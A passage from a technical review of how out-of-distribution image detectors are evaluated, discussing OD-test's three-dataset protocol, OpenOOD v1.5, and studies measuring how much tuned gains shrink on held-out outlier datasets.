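The badly wrong model in that example happened to suit its outliers. Tuning a detector on samples of the test outliers can also make it suit those particular outliers, so OD-test takes its tuning and test outliers from different datasets.

### The procedure

*Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018, first version) gives the procedure as an algorithm that takes one detector and one source dataset, split into training, validation and test images.

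1. Train whatever the detector needs on the source training images. For maximum softmax probability this is the shared classifier.
2. Pick an outlier dataset v, and fit the reject function to tell the source validation images from v.
3. Pick a different outlier dataset t, and measure how accurately the finished reject function tells the source test images from t, with equal numbers of each.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other t, then go back to step 2 for the next v.
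5. Average all the accuracies.

With n outlier datasets for source s, the result is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{v} \sum_{t \neq v} \text{acc}(r_{s,v},\, t)$$

where $r_{s,v}$ is the reject function fitted on s and v. Setting t = v instead would give the older two-dataset experiment.

Take a softmax threshold with CIFAR-10 as the source, MNIST digits as validation outliers and CIFAR-100 photographs as test outliers. Step 1 trains a network to sort CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. The reject function then has one free number, a threshold τ, and it rejects any image whose largest softmax probability is below τ. Say the probabilities for five images of each kind are:

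| Images | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, validation | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
| MNIST (validation outliers) | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 (test outliers) | 0.93, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.50 |

In step 2, any τ between 0.40 and 0.70 classifies all ten validation images correctly, so we might choose the midpoint, 0.55. In step 3, this threshold accepts all five CIFAR-10 test images but rejects only one CIFAR-100 image, the one at 0.50, so it gets 6 of the 10 images right, or 60%. A two-dataset experiment that tested on more MNIST digits would probably have given an accuracy of nearly 100%. We would then test the same τ on Tiny ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST and the other outlier datasets before fitting a new τ on the next v.

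Other detectors fit much more than one number in step 2:

| Detector | Fitted on the validation outliers |
|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | A threshold |
| Autoencoder | A typical reconstruction error, and the largest allowed deviation from it |
| ODIN | The size of the pixel change, the temperature and a threshold |
| ScoreSVM | A weight for each logit, and a threshold |
| BinClass | Every weight of a VGG or ResNet network |

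BinClass is the study's name for a network trained directly to separate the source from the validation outliers. The autoencoder needs two numbers because Shafaei and colleagues found that it can rebuild outliers either unusually well or badly, so their rule rejects inputs whose reconstruction error is unusually low or high.

A detector that needs no outliers skips step 2. It has one reject function per source, which the experimenter tests once on each outlier dataset. None of the detectors in the study worked this way. Even PixelCNN++, which learns its density model from source images alone, used validation outliers to set its threshold. Results from the shorter loop would still be comparable with the others, because each test dataset has the same weight, 1/n, in both averages.

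### Counting the experiments

On their project page, Shafaei and colleagues list nine datasets, six of which can be the source:

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Classes | As source: training / validation / test | As outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 70,000 |
| NotMNIST | 784 | 10 | Never | 18,600 |
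| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 40,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 40,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 110,000 |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 10 | 5,000 / 4,000 / 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Uniform noise | Any | None | Never | As many as needed |
| Gaussian noise | Any | None | Never | As many as needed |

The outliers have to match the source in image size and number, so Shafaei and colleagues resize them and trim the data to equal numbers. They also drop any outlier classes that the source contains. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, for example, have nine classes in common.

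With six sources and eight possible outlier datasets for each, there should be 6 × 8 = 48 pairs of source and outliers and 6 × 8 × 7 = 336 triplets. The conference poster by Shafaei and colleagues reports 46 and 308, so two pairs are missing. They belong to two different sources, because removing one outlier dataset from each of two sources leaves 4 × 56 + 2 × 42 = 308 triplets, while removing two from a single source would leave 5 × 56 + 30 = 310.

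The two sources are probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They share nine of their ten classes, so removing the shared classes would leave almost nothing to test on. A later study made the same exclusion. The tables in *Supplementary Material to “Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity”* use STL-10 as outliers for CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10. This identification is an inference from the totals, and it doesn't fit the poster's figure of 54 experiments per source. The reconstruction gives 56 for four sources and 42 for the other two.

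The study's total of about 10,000 experiments counts each version of a detector separately, so ODIN on VGG and ODIN on ResNet contribute 308 each. Thirty-four versions would give 10,472 experiments. The 308 results for one version are not fully independent, because they come from only 46 fitted reject functions and even fewer trained backbones. This dependence affects the error bars.

### What the study found in 2018

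BinClass separated the two datasets it was trained on almost perfectly, usually after a few passes through the data. On a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68% with both VGG and ResNet, compared with 50% for guessing.

The other detectors did well mainly on small, simple images. Autoencoders were almost perfect with MNIST as the source but got much worse on more complex datasets. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels matched or beat the other detectors on the simplest datasets but were close to chance on the largest images. Average accuracies on those images ranged from roughly 60% to 78%, and ODIN was the best detector.

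Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the number of classes affected accuracy more than the number of pixels did. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, all the same size, but accuracy dropped considerably from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 for every detector except nearest neighbours. The conclusion is plausible for softmax and ODIN, which depend on one class getting a high probability.

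They also tried a training loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, which lets a network give every class a low value when an input belongs to none of them. This loss lowered the detectors' accuracy on average, even though it seems well suited to detecting outliers.

The study's ranking hasn't lasted. Hsu (2020) cited the study in *Generalized ODIN* as further confirmation of ODIN's performance, but ODIN does worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark. The drop from near-perfect to 68% is the more durable result because it concerns how people test detectors.

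### Does the argument for a third dataset hold?

The argument for using separate outlier datasets starts from the claim that nobody can sample the outliers a system will encounter in use. A detector fitted on one outlier dataset may therefore learn features specific to that dataset. Testing on another dataset should expose this, and averaging over many combinations of datasets should give a fair estimate of the detector's performance in use.

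Some kinds of outliers can be collected in advance, but others can't. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reused OD-test's code on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and divided medical outliers into images unrelated to the task, badly prepared images and unseen conditions. A hospital can't collect examples of a disease that no one has seen, but it can easily collect badly prepared X-rays, such as side views sent to a system for frontal ones. If these are the outliers it cares about, it should tune on them and test on fresh examples of them, because using a third dataset would only make the estimate of the detector's performance worse.

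BinClass is good evidence that a detector can learn the peculiarities of its tuning outliers. Testing on held-back images from the same outlier dataset wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those images share the same peculiarities. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) has since measured the effect by holding out whole outlier datasets.

But BinClass is an extreme case because it fits a whole network. A single threshold can be badly placed, but it can't encode what a particular dataset looks like. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) offers some support for this distinction. It reports that detectors' performance can vary a lot with the choice of tuning outliers, and proposes a way to tune them using only the network's own training data. The proposed method consistently outperformed other tuning methods for detectors with many constants, but was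 only comparable for detectors with few.

Cao and colleagues' best detector on average was a binary classifier, and they describe the detectors that worked best in their study as "almost opposite" to OD-test's. They attribute this to the different images and tasks, but the classifiers also differed. OD-test's BinClass trained a whole network on one outlier dataset, while theirs was a logistic regression on the features of an existing classifier. For unrelated images, it also learned from three outlier datasets at once, which they suspect helped it generalise. So a simple classifier tuned on varied outliers may work well even though BinClass didn't.

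Testing on another dataset exposes overfitting only if the two outlier datasets differ enough. Suppose the source dataset is MNIST and we tune on CIFAR-10 and test on STL-10. The detector has already seen photographs of nine of the ten test classes. OD-test's rule allows this, as well as tuning on uniform noise and testing on Gaussian noise. Shafaei and colleagues recognise that similar validation and test outliers can make an overfitted detector look good, so they run every combination. This reduces the problem, but the easy combinations still count towards the average.

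The rule also does not cover choices that researchers make before step 2. If they try ten designs and publish the one that does best on the test outliers, they have tuned on those outliers, even if they fitted every constant on another dataset.

### When nothing is fitted

Because AUROC needs no threshold, a detector with no other constants to fit gets the same result on test outliers t whichever v the experimenter picks, and the triplet average reduces to an ordinary average:

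$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{v} \sum_{t \neq v} \text{AUROC}_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \text{AUROC}_t$$

Each test dataset appears n − 1 times with the same value. The 308 experiments for maximum softmax probability would then contain only 46 different results, and the validation outliers would not affect them.

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reused OD-test in this way. It replaced accuracy with AUROC, added more outlier datasets and trained each network five times from different random starting weights. It tested three published detectors: maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the full Mahalanobis method, which also learns how to weight several layers.

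Their own detector replaces the classifier's last layer so that the score for each class is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a vector the network learns for that class. The largest cosine measures how familiar the image is. The detector has no constant to tune on outliers.

The table gives the results for a DenseNet backbone trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the test outliers. Each entry is the mean AUROC in percent, with its standard deviation in brackets.

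| Detector | Tuned on SVHN | Tuned on other outlier datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.36 (2.83) | 77.36 (2.83) |
| ODIN | 91.60 (0.73) | 80.18 (5.87) |
| Mahalanobis, full version | 96.48 (0.68) | 68.85 (29.66) |
| Scaled cosine | 96.90 (0.79) | 96.90 (0.79) |

Softmax and scaled cosine have the same figures in both columns because they have nothing to tune. ODIN loses 11 points. Mahalanobis, which has more to fit, loses 28 and drops from far above softmax to below it. Its standard deviation is so large that some of its results must have been worse than guessing. If every AUROC were between 50% and 100%, the standard deviation could be at most about 24 points with a mean of 68.85%.

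The result is milder when the backbone is a Wide ResNet, another common image network. Mahalanobis drops from 97.96% to 86.67% but still beats softmax (79.82%) and ODIN (83.05%).

Techapanurak and colleagues also tuned Mahalanobis without real outliers, using source images with small changes designed to fool the classifier, and concluded that the results were just as unstable. Their figures for DenseNet and CIFAR-100 look better than that. Tuning on altered source images beat the average over real tuning datasets on all 13 outlier datasets, with 93.16% against 68.85% on SVHN. But it wasn't reliably better elsewhere. With Wide ResNet and CIFAR-10, this tuning got 73.55% on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, compared with 84.19% for tuning on real outliers. Tests of detectors with many constants should probably include a version tuned without real outliers, to show whether the validation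 outliers help at all.

Scaled cosine clearly outperforms the other methods in this comparison, but at least one choice behind it depended on the test outliers. The network multiplies its cosines by a scale before the softmax, and the best fixed scale depends on the in-distribution dataset. With resized Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, a scale of 128 gives an AUROC of 62.02% on CIFAR-10 and 94.82% on CIFAR-100. Techapanurak and colleagues avoid choosing a value by having the network predict the scale for each image.

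They also switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the last layer. Their supporting experiment again uses resized Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of their test outlier datasets. The change raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 91.30% to 95.84%. The advantage over softmax on SVHN is nearly 20 points, so this choice is unlikely to account for all of it. Still, developers can tune a detector's design even if it has no constants to tune, and the only real protection is to test on an outlier dataset that they didn't use during development. The modified network is also slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100 than Wide ResNet (78.53% instead of 81.04%), so the backbone isn't quite the same.

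### What accuracy mixes together

Shafaei and colleagues chose accuracy for practical reasons. Papers in the field reported several metrics on many pairs of datasets, and a new detector could usually be presented as the best on at least one of them. When the classes are balanced, accuracy is a single number that is easy to average. It also tests the threshold as well as the score, and a real system needs a threshold.

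The drawback is that either the score or the threshold can cause low accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 example, the detector classified 60% of the test images correctly. Its AUROC on the CIFAR-100 outliers is 20/25 = 0.80, and a threshold of 0.90 would have raised its accuracy to 80%. Of the 40 percentage points lost, 20 are therefore due to the score, which no threshold could recover, and 20 are due to a threshold that suited MNIST but not CIFAR-100.

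Very easy validation outliers make this worse, because they hardly constrain the threshold. Every τ between 0.40 and 0.70 was perfect on the validation images, but on the test images, 0.69 gets 60% and 0.45 gets 50%, which is no better than guessing. The test result therefore partly depends on how the software chooses among tied thresholds.

Low accuracy can result from a score that separates inliers from outliers poorly or from a badly chosen threshold. A poor score means that the detector needs replacing, but a poor threshold may only need to be set another way, such as by ignoring outliers and choosing the τ that accepts 95% of the source validation images. To distinguish the two problems, an experimenter could report the accuracy at the tuned threshold alongside either AUROC or the best accuracy that any threshold could have reached on the same test images.

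The even mix of source images and outliers also affects which threshold looks best. In the example, τ = 0.90 has an accuracy of 80%, compared with 60% for τ = 0.55. If only one input in a hundred were an outlier, τ = 0.90 would still score 80%, but τ = 0.55 would score 99.2% despite missing four out of five outliers. Shafaei and colleagues leave system builders to weigh rare outliers against false alarms.

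### Averaging over every triplet

The average weights all 308 triplets equally, however unlikely their outliers are in practice. If the reconstruction above is right, 80 triplets (about a quarter) use random noise as the test outliers, and 148 (almost half) use it for validation, testing or both.

Even when the source dataset consists of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or STL-10), the test outliers are photographs in only 66 of the 196 triplets. In the rest, the detector has to tell photographs from digits, letters, clothing on a plain background or noise.

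The mix of outlier datasets in the tests can decide which detector ranks first. Suppose detector A scores 95% on digits, clothing and noise but 60% on photographs, while detector B scores 80% on the first three and 75% on photographs. If a third of the tests use photographs, A averages 83.3% and B 78.3%. Someone who runs a photo classifier would probably still want B.

The choice of sources has a similar effect. In OD-test, comparing an image with its single nearest neighbour in raw pixels did better on average than maximum softmax probability. The nearest-neighbour method works best on simple greyscale images, and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the source in 112 of the 308 triplets. The breakdown by source shows that it does poorly on Tiny ImageNet, but doesn't separate likely outliers from unlikely ones.

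The equal weights are defensible because nobody knows how often each kind of outlier will turn up, and any other weights would give researchers one more thing to adjust until their detector wins. Noise is also useful as a minimum test, since a detector that accepts random pixels as a photograph has an obvious fault. But weighting datasets equally is still a choice, and the weights depend on which datasets happened to be available. Adding a third kind of noise would change every average.

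It is more informative to report each kind of outlier separately, as Cao and colleagues did. Many of their detectors handled unrelated and badly prepared chest X-rays adequately, but none did significantly better than guessing on X-rays showing conditions missing from the training data. An overall average would have hidden this. If a single number is necessary, experimenters can choose a weight $w_t$ for each test dataset before seeing any results, with the weights adding up to 1, and report

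$$\sum_{t} w_t\, \overline{\text{acc}}_t$$

where $\overline{\text{acc}}_t$ is the detector's accuracy on t, averaged over the validation outliers.

The validation outliers can be unrealistic too. About a quarter of the triplets use only random noise to tune a detector for photographs, which a developer is unlikely to do. Cao and colleagues thought a developer would realistically collect several outlier datasets and then meet inputs that differ from all of them. In the frontal chest X-ray experiments, they divided the unrelated images used as outliers into 14 groups, tuned on three chosen at random and tested on the other 11. They repeated each evaluation ten times with new random choices.

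Another option is to tune on all the outlier datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. With OD-test's datasets, that would take 46 fits and 46 tests per detector, compared with 46 fits and 308 tests for the full set of triplets. This is closer to what a careful developer does, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of a single tuning dataset. The figures for Mahalanobis suggest that this dependence is worth measuring for a detector with many constants, so an experimenter with enough compute should run both procedures.

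## How much of a tuned gain survives a new outlier dataset

The full Mahalanobis method lost 28 points of AUROC on SVHN when Techapanurak and colleagues tuned it on other outlier datasets. How much a detector loses depends on which outliers the developer tunes it on and what it can learn from them.

### Four ways to choose the tuning outliers

| Rule | Tuning outliers | What can raise the score without helping on new outliers |
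|---|---|---|
| Test images | The test outliers themselves | Quirks of single images and of the whole dataset |
| Same dataset | Other images from the test dataset | Quirks of the dataset |
| Designated dataset | One validation dataset, used for every test | A resemblance between that dataset and some of the test datasets |
| Leave one out | Every outlier dataset except the test dataset | Whatever the benchmark's datasets happen to share |

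Say the test outliers are the house numbers of SVHN. A flexible detector tuned on the test images can memorise them. If the developer tunes on half of SVHN and tests on the other half, memorising no longer helps, but the detector can still learn to recognise digits. It would then pass the test but might accept photographs of food as in-distribution. Leave-one-out tuning uses all the outlier datasets except SVHN, so the detector has to rely on what they have in common with it. OD-test also keeps the test dataset out of the tuning, but it tunes on one other dataset at a time and rotates through them all.

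Researchers in domain generalisation have dealt with the same problem in testing classifiers on familiar classes in an unfamiliar setting, such as photographs after training on cartoons and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, use the term "oracle selection" for choosing a model's settings on data from the test domain. They use separate images for choosing settings and for the final score, so their version corresponds to same-dataset tuning, but they still don't consider it a valid way to benchmark. They accept it only as a stopgap for methods that have no other selection rule, provided the paper labels the results and limits access to the test domain, since unlimited access would make it possible to train on that domain. In their own experiments, they allowed 20 settings per method and no early stopping.

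Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings. For OOD detection, this would mean comparing pairs of a score and a tuning rule, which seems right. Consistent tuning can change the conclusions a lot. When they tuned everything carefully, ordinary training on the pooled data reached state-of-the-art accuracy without any specialised method. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes a large gap between choosing a model on the test domain and choosing it on the training domains. Models chosen on the training domains often did poorly on the test domain despite high validation accuracy.

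### OpenOOD v1.5's validation set

OpenOOD v1.5 follows the designated-dataset rule. Zhang and colleagues give each source its own outliers for training, validation and testing:

| Source | Training outliers | Validation outliers | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
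| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | Part of OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | None | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The three sets of outliers must share no classes. For the CIFAR sources, Zhang and colleagues used 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for validation and excluded them from the test. They built TIN-597 from the 800 ImageNet classes that Tiny ImageNet doesn't use, after removing 203 that were too close to CIFAR's classes. The first version of OpenOOD allowed some classes to appear in both the training and test outliers, so methods that trained on outliers were partly doing ordinary supervised classification.

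If a post-hoc detector has hyperparameters, the software tries candidate values on the validation images, keeps those with the best AUROC, and uses them on every test dataset. The in-distribution validation images are 1,000 of CIFAR's 10,000 test images, or 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The final test excludes these images.

Two sets of images can have different classes and still come from the same dataset. For CIFAR-10, the validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, and so does half of the near-OOD average. For ImageNet-1K, the validation images come from OpenImage-O, and so does a third of the far-OOD average. On those test datasets, the designated-dataset rule is close to same-dataset tuning, though the CIFAR-10 test uses classes that weren't seen in validation.

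When a method learns a lot from its outliers, it can matter whether the test data share an origin with them. Outlier Exposure, trained with TIN-597, has the best near-OOD AUROC in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, 88.30% against 80.27% for plain softmax. On far-OOD data it gets 81.41%, less than nearest neighbours get without any outliers (82.40%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, which are both subsets of ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure beats softmax on near-OOD data (84.84% against 83.34%) but loses to it on far-OOD data (89.02% against 90.13%). A benchmark could easily report each average a second time without the test dataset that shares an origin with the tuning or training outliers.

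### Measuring what survives

In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Donghoon Lee and Shinjin Kang measured how much of a fitted detector's gain disappears on a new dataset. They used 11 public ImageNet classifiers, from ResNet-18 to large transformers, with OpenOOD's five outlier datasets. For CIFAR-100, they trained six architectures with three random seeds each and used six outlier datasets.

They split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and each outlier dataset t into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. The within-dataset protocol fits a detector on A and $t_a$. The hold-out protocol fits it on A and the fitting halves of all the other outlier datasets. Both protocols test on B and $t_b$:

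$$w(t) = \text{AUROC}(\hat{s}_{A \cup t_a} \mid B, t_b), \qquad h(t) = \text{AUROC}\big(\hat{s}_{A \cup \bigcup_{u \neq t} u_a} \mid B, t_b\big)$$

Here $\hat{s}_X$ is the score that the fitting rule produces from images X. Inflation is the average difference over the set T of outlier datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \big( w(t) - h(t) \big)$$

The two protocols use the same fitting rule, the same ID images and the same test images, so the difference must come from the choice of outlier datasets for fitting. Memorised images can't contribute to it, because neither protocol tests on images it used for fitting.

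To tell how much a fit gains in the first place, Lee and Kang needed a good score with nothing fitted to outliers. Theirs, VarRatio, starts from the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ between an image and each class average, after scaling every feature vector to length one:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

A familiar image should be close to one class and far from most others, so its minimum distance is small, the variance of its distances is large, and its score is low. Weighting the formula's two terms equally is still a choice, but tuning that weight and one other constant on the ImageNet test sets would have added only 0.54 points on average. Lee and Kang also picked constants for four rival detectors on the test sets, which is acceptable here because it can only help the rivals. All four still had a lower average AUROC than VarRatio on both benchmarks.

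The main results are AUROC in percent, averaged over backbones and outlier datasets:

| What they fitted | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 1 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
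| Neural network on the same 13 scores | About 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear fit on all whitened features | One per feature | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Whitening rescales the features so that variation within a class is about equal in every direction. The 13 summary scores include the distance to the nearest class, the energy, and the gap between the two largest logits.

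The linear fit on all the features appears to add 9.78 points on ImageNet, but only 2.52 remain on a held-out outlier dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14. The drop looks worse at a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. At that threshold, the ImageNet fit appears to accept 4.98% of outliers, but it accepts 35.32% of those from a held-out dataset. For CIFAR-100, the two figures are 26.20% and 79.84%, compared with 72.72% for VarRatio.

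A detector with high inflation can still be good. The linear fit on ImageNet features has an inflation of 7.26 points, but its held-out AUROC is the best in the table and beats VarRatio's on all 11 backbones. The held-out figure is the one to use for ranking detectors, since inflation only measures how misleading the within-dataset figure is.

An average over five datasets also hides large differences. For the same linear fit on ImageNet, inflation is 2.76 points on OpenImage-O and 15.13 on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset. Pooling may explain part of this gap, because SSB-hard supplies 55.6% of the ImageNet outliers and holding it out removes more than half of the outlier images available for fitting.

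### The single constant

The one-constant detector in the table subtracts a multiple of the variance from the nearest distance:

$$\min_c d_c(x) - \alpha \, \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

When Lee and Kang tuned α on images from the test dataset, inflation was 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Tuning on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset for each benchmark gave almost the same result as tuning on the other test datasets, with 89.40% versus 89.41% on ImageNet and 80.74% versus 80.73% on CIFAR-100. The validation datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, were also among the test datasets, so α was tuned and tested on the same dataset in one case per benchmark, but this overlap was evidently too small to matter.

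Setting the constant α to zero gives Mahalanobis++, whose AUROC is lower than the tuned version's by about two points on ImageNet and one and a half on CIFAR-100. But VarRatio does about as well as the tuned version, so here the validation outliers provided almost nothing that a better formula couldn't.

On CIFAR-100, the difference between the two ways of tuning varied by architecture from −1.19 to +0.52 points, which the averages don't show. It never exceeded 0.28 points in either direction on ImageNet.

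A tuned constant may not carry over to a new network, even if it carries over to new outliers. The best α on OpenImage-O was 0.0761 for one ResNet-50 checkpoint and 0.0073 for another that differed only in its training recipe. *Catalyst* (2026), which clips activation statistics at a chosen percentile, uses percentiles of 60 and 95 for CIFAR networks but 15 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. A comparison on several backbones should therefore retune each detector on each one.

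### A length and an angle

Lee and Kang explain inflation geometrically, treating each image as a point in feature space. The ID images form one cloud, and each outlier dataset forms another some distance away. A linear detector scores each image by how far it lies along a chosen direction. If the fit includes images from the test dataset, the best direction runs straight from the ID cloud to that dataset's cloud. If it doesn't, the detector has to use the average direction of the other outlier datasets. The wider the angle between these two directions, the worse the detector separates the new dataset from the ID images.

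To make this exact, let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the mean features of outlier dataset t and those of the ID data, and let Σ be a covariance matrix that all the clouds share. The separation d′ is the difference between the mean outlier score and the mean ID score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For a linear score with weights w,

$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta_t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

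The best weights for dataset t are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$, and substituting them gives a separation of $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert$, the length of the displacement after whitening. The hold-out fit uses $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta$ instead, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average displacement of the other datasets, weighted by their numbers of images. That gives $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between $\Delta_t$ and $\bar\Delta$. The loss is therefore

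$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert \,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same variance, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An outlier dataset at distance 2 therefore has a within-dataset AUROC of 92.1%. Its held-out AUROC is 90.8% if the other datasets lie in a direction 20 degrees away from it, and 76.0% if the angle is 60 degrees.

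Across 274 combinations of backbone and input on ImageNet, the correlation between the formula's predicted rankings and the measured rankings was 0.973. The formula predicted the size of the loss less accurately, with the measured loss ranging from three quarters to five thirds of the prediction. The derivation assumes a linear score and equal covariances, so it applies to the neural networks only by analogy.

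Lee and Kang point out that a developer can compute the formula from the fitting images, without running the hold-out tests. This saves some work, but $\bar\Delta$ comes from other outlier datasets, so a developer with only one outlier dataset can't use the formula. The formula also doesn't predict the loss on a dataset that nobody has collected, because that dataset's angle is unknown.

### Parameter count and class identity

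A fit with many parameters may do badly on new data because it overfits. To test this, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as the input and replaced the linear fit with increasingly large networks, up to 540,000 parameters. On ImageNet, the within-dataset AUROC rose from 92.09% to 93.36%, while the held-out AUROC fell from 90.15% to 89.81%. Adding parameters had a small effect compared with changing the input. A linear fit on all the features has far fewer parameters than the largest network but about twice the inflation.

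According to Lee and Kang, it matters more whether the input reveals which ID class an image is close to. On ImageNet, an image's distances to the class averages form a list of 1,000 numbers. If the list is in class order, a linear fit could learn, for example, that pictures of surfaces tend to lie near the honeycomb class. That would help it recognise the Textures dataset but not photographs of plants. Sorting the list from smallest to largest keeps every number but removes the information about which class each one belongs to.

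They compared linear fits on the sorted and unsorted lists, adding the squared length of the feature vector to both. In a second comparison, they set the 13 summary scores, which don't reveal the class either, against 13 random projections of the features, which can:

| Input to the linear fit | Reveals the class? | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
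|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | No | 92.05 | 88.94 | 86.85 | 80.02 |
| Unsorted distances | Yes | 98.44 | 90.11 | 92.95 | 76.12 |
| 13 summary scores | No | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 random projections | Yes | 69.35 | 58.44 | 75.11 | 54.70 |

In both comparisons, the input that reveals the class inflated more on all 17 backbones. The unsorted distances inflate by 8.3 points, against 3.1 for the sorted ones, even though they make a better ImageNet detector, including when held out. Poor detection therefore doesn't explain their larger inflation, though it may make the gaps of the random projections, which are poor detectors, more erratic.

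On ImageNet, the outlier clouds are nearly three times as far from the ID cloud in the 13 summary scores as in the 13 random projections (average lengths of 1.61 and 0.55), but their displacements are also more closely aligned (average cosines of 0.891 and 0.403). Multiplying the average length by one minus the average cosine gives predicted losses of about 0.18 and 0.33 in units of d′, and Lee and Kang measured 0.17 and 0.41. Two outlier datasets that lie near different classes can look the same in scores that don't identify the class, so their displacements point almost the same way.

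The sorting control hides the class, but it also puts the nearest distance in a fixed position, where a linear fit can use it directly. No linear fit can compute the smallest number in an unsorted list. Since the distance to the nearest class is a good general sign of unfamiliarity, the fit on unsorted distances may inflate partly because it lacks this sign and has to use clues specific to one dataset. Lee and Kang's conclusion that class information drives the inflation is plausible, but the control doesn't isolate class information. A nonlinear fit on the unsorted list could test the alternative explanation.

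### When one validation dataset is enough

These results weaken the case for running every triplet when a detector has only one constant to tune. If tuning α on one sensible dataset gives the same AUROC as tuning it on all the others, rotating through validation datasets mostly repeats the result.

But α is one constant in one family of detectors, and Lee and Kang tried one designated dataset per benchmark. Other detectors are more sensitive to the choice of tuning dataset. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* shows that the ranking of several recent detectors by FPR95 can change with the tuning dataset, on both of the networks tested. When Techapanurak and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis method for a CIFAR-100 network, resized scenes were among the best tuning outliers for detecting Tiny ImageNet, but digits or letters were best for detecting clothing, so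 no single designated dataset would have suited both.

The result for α doesn't cover thresholds either, because Lee and Kang never fitted a threshold to outliers. Such a threshold is also a single constant, yet the softmax threshold in the earlier example fell from perfect accuracy on MNIST digits to 60% on CIFAR-100 photographs.

An experimenter can check whether one validation dataset is enough by tuning the constants on each available outlier dataset in turn. If the test scores barely change, the designated dataset is enough for the main comparison. This check takes little compute for most post-hoc detectors, since the network has to process each image only once.

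Another option is to tune without outlier datasets. *Catalyst* adds random noise to ID images and treats the results as outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* removes a few random classes from the training set, retrains the classifier and uses the removed classes as outliers. It repeats this with different classes and keeps the constants that work best on average. Lee and Kang used this class-removal method to choose α on CIFAR-100. The chosen value varied tenfold depending on which classes were removed, and the detector did worse than VarRatio. This is unsurprising because the detector has only one constant, and the method mainly helps detectors with many. When noisy images serve as the outliers, the tuned detector's performance depends significantly on how strong the noise is.

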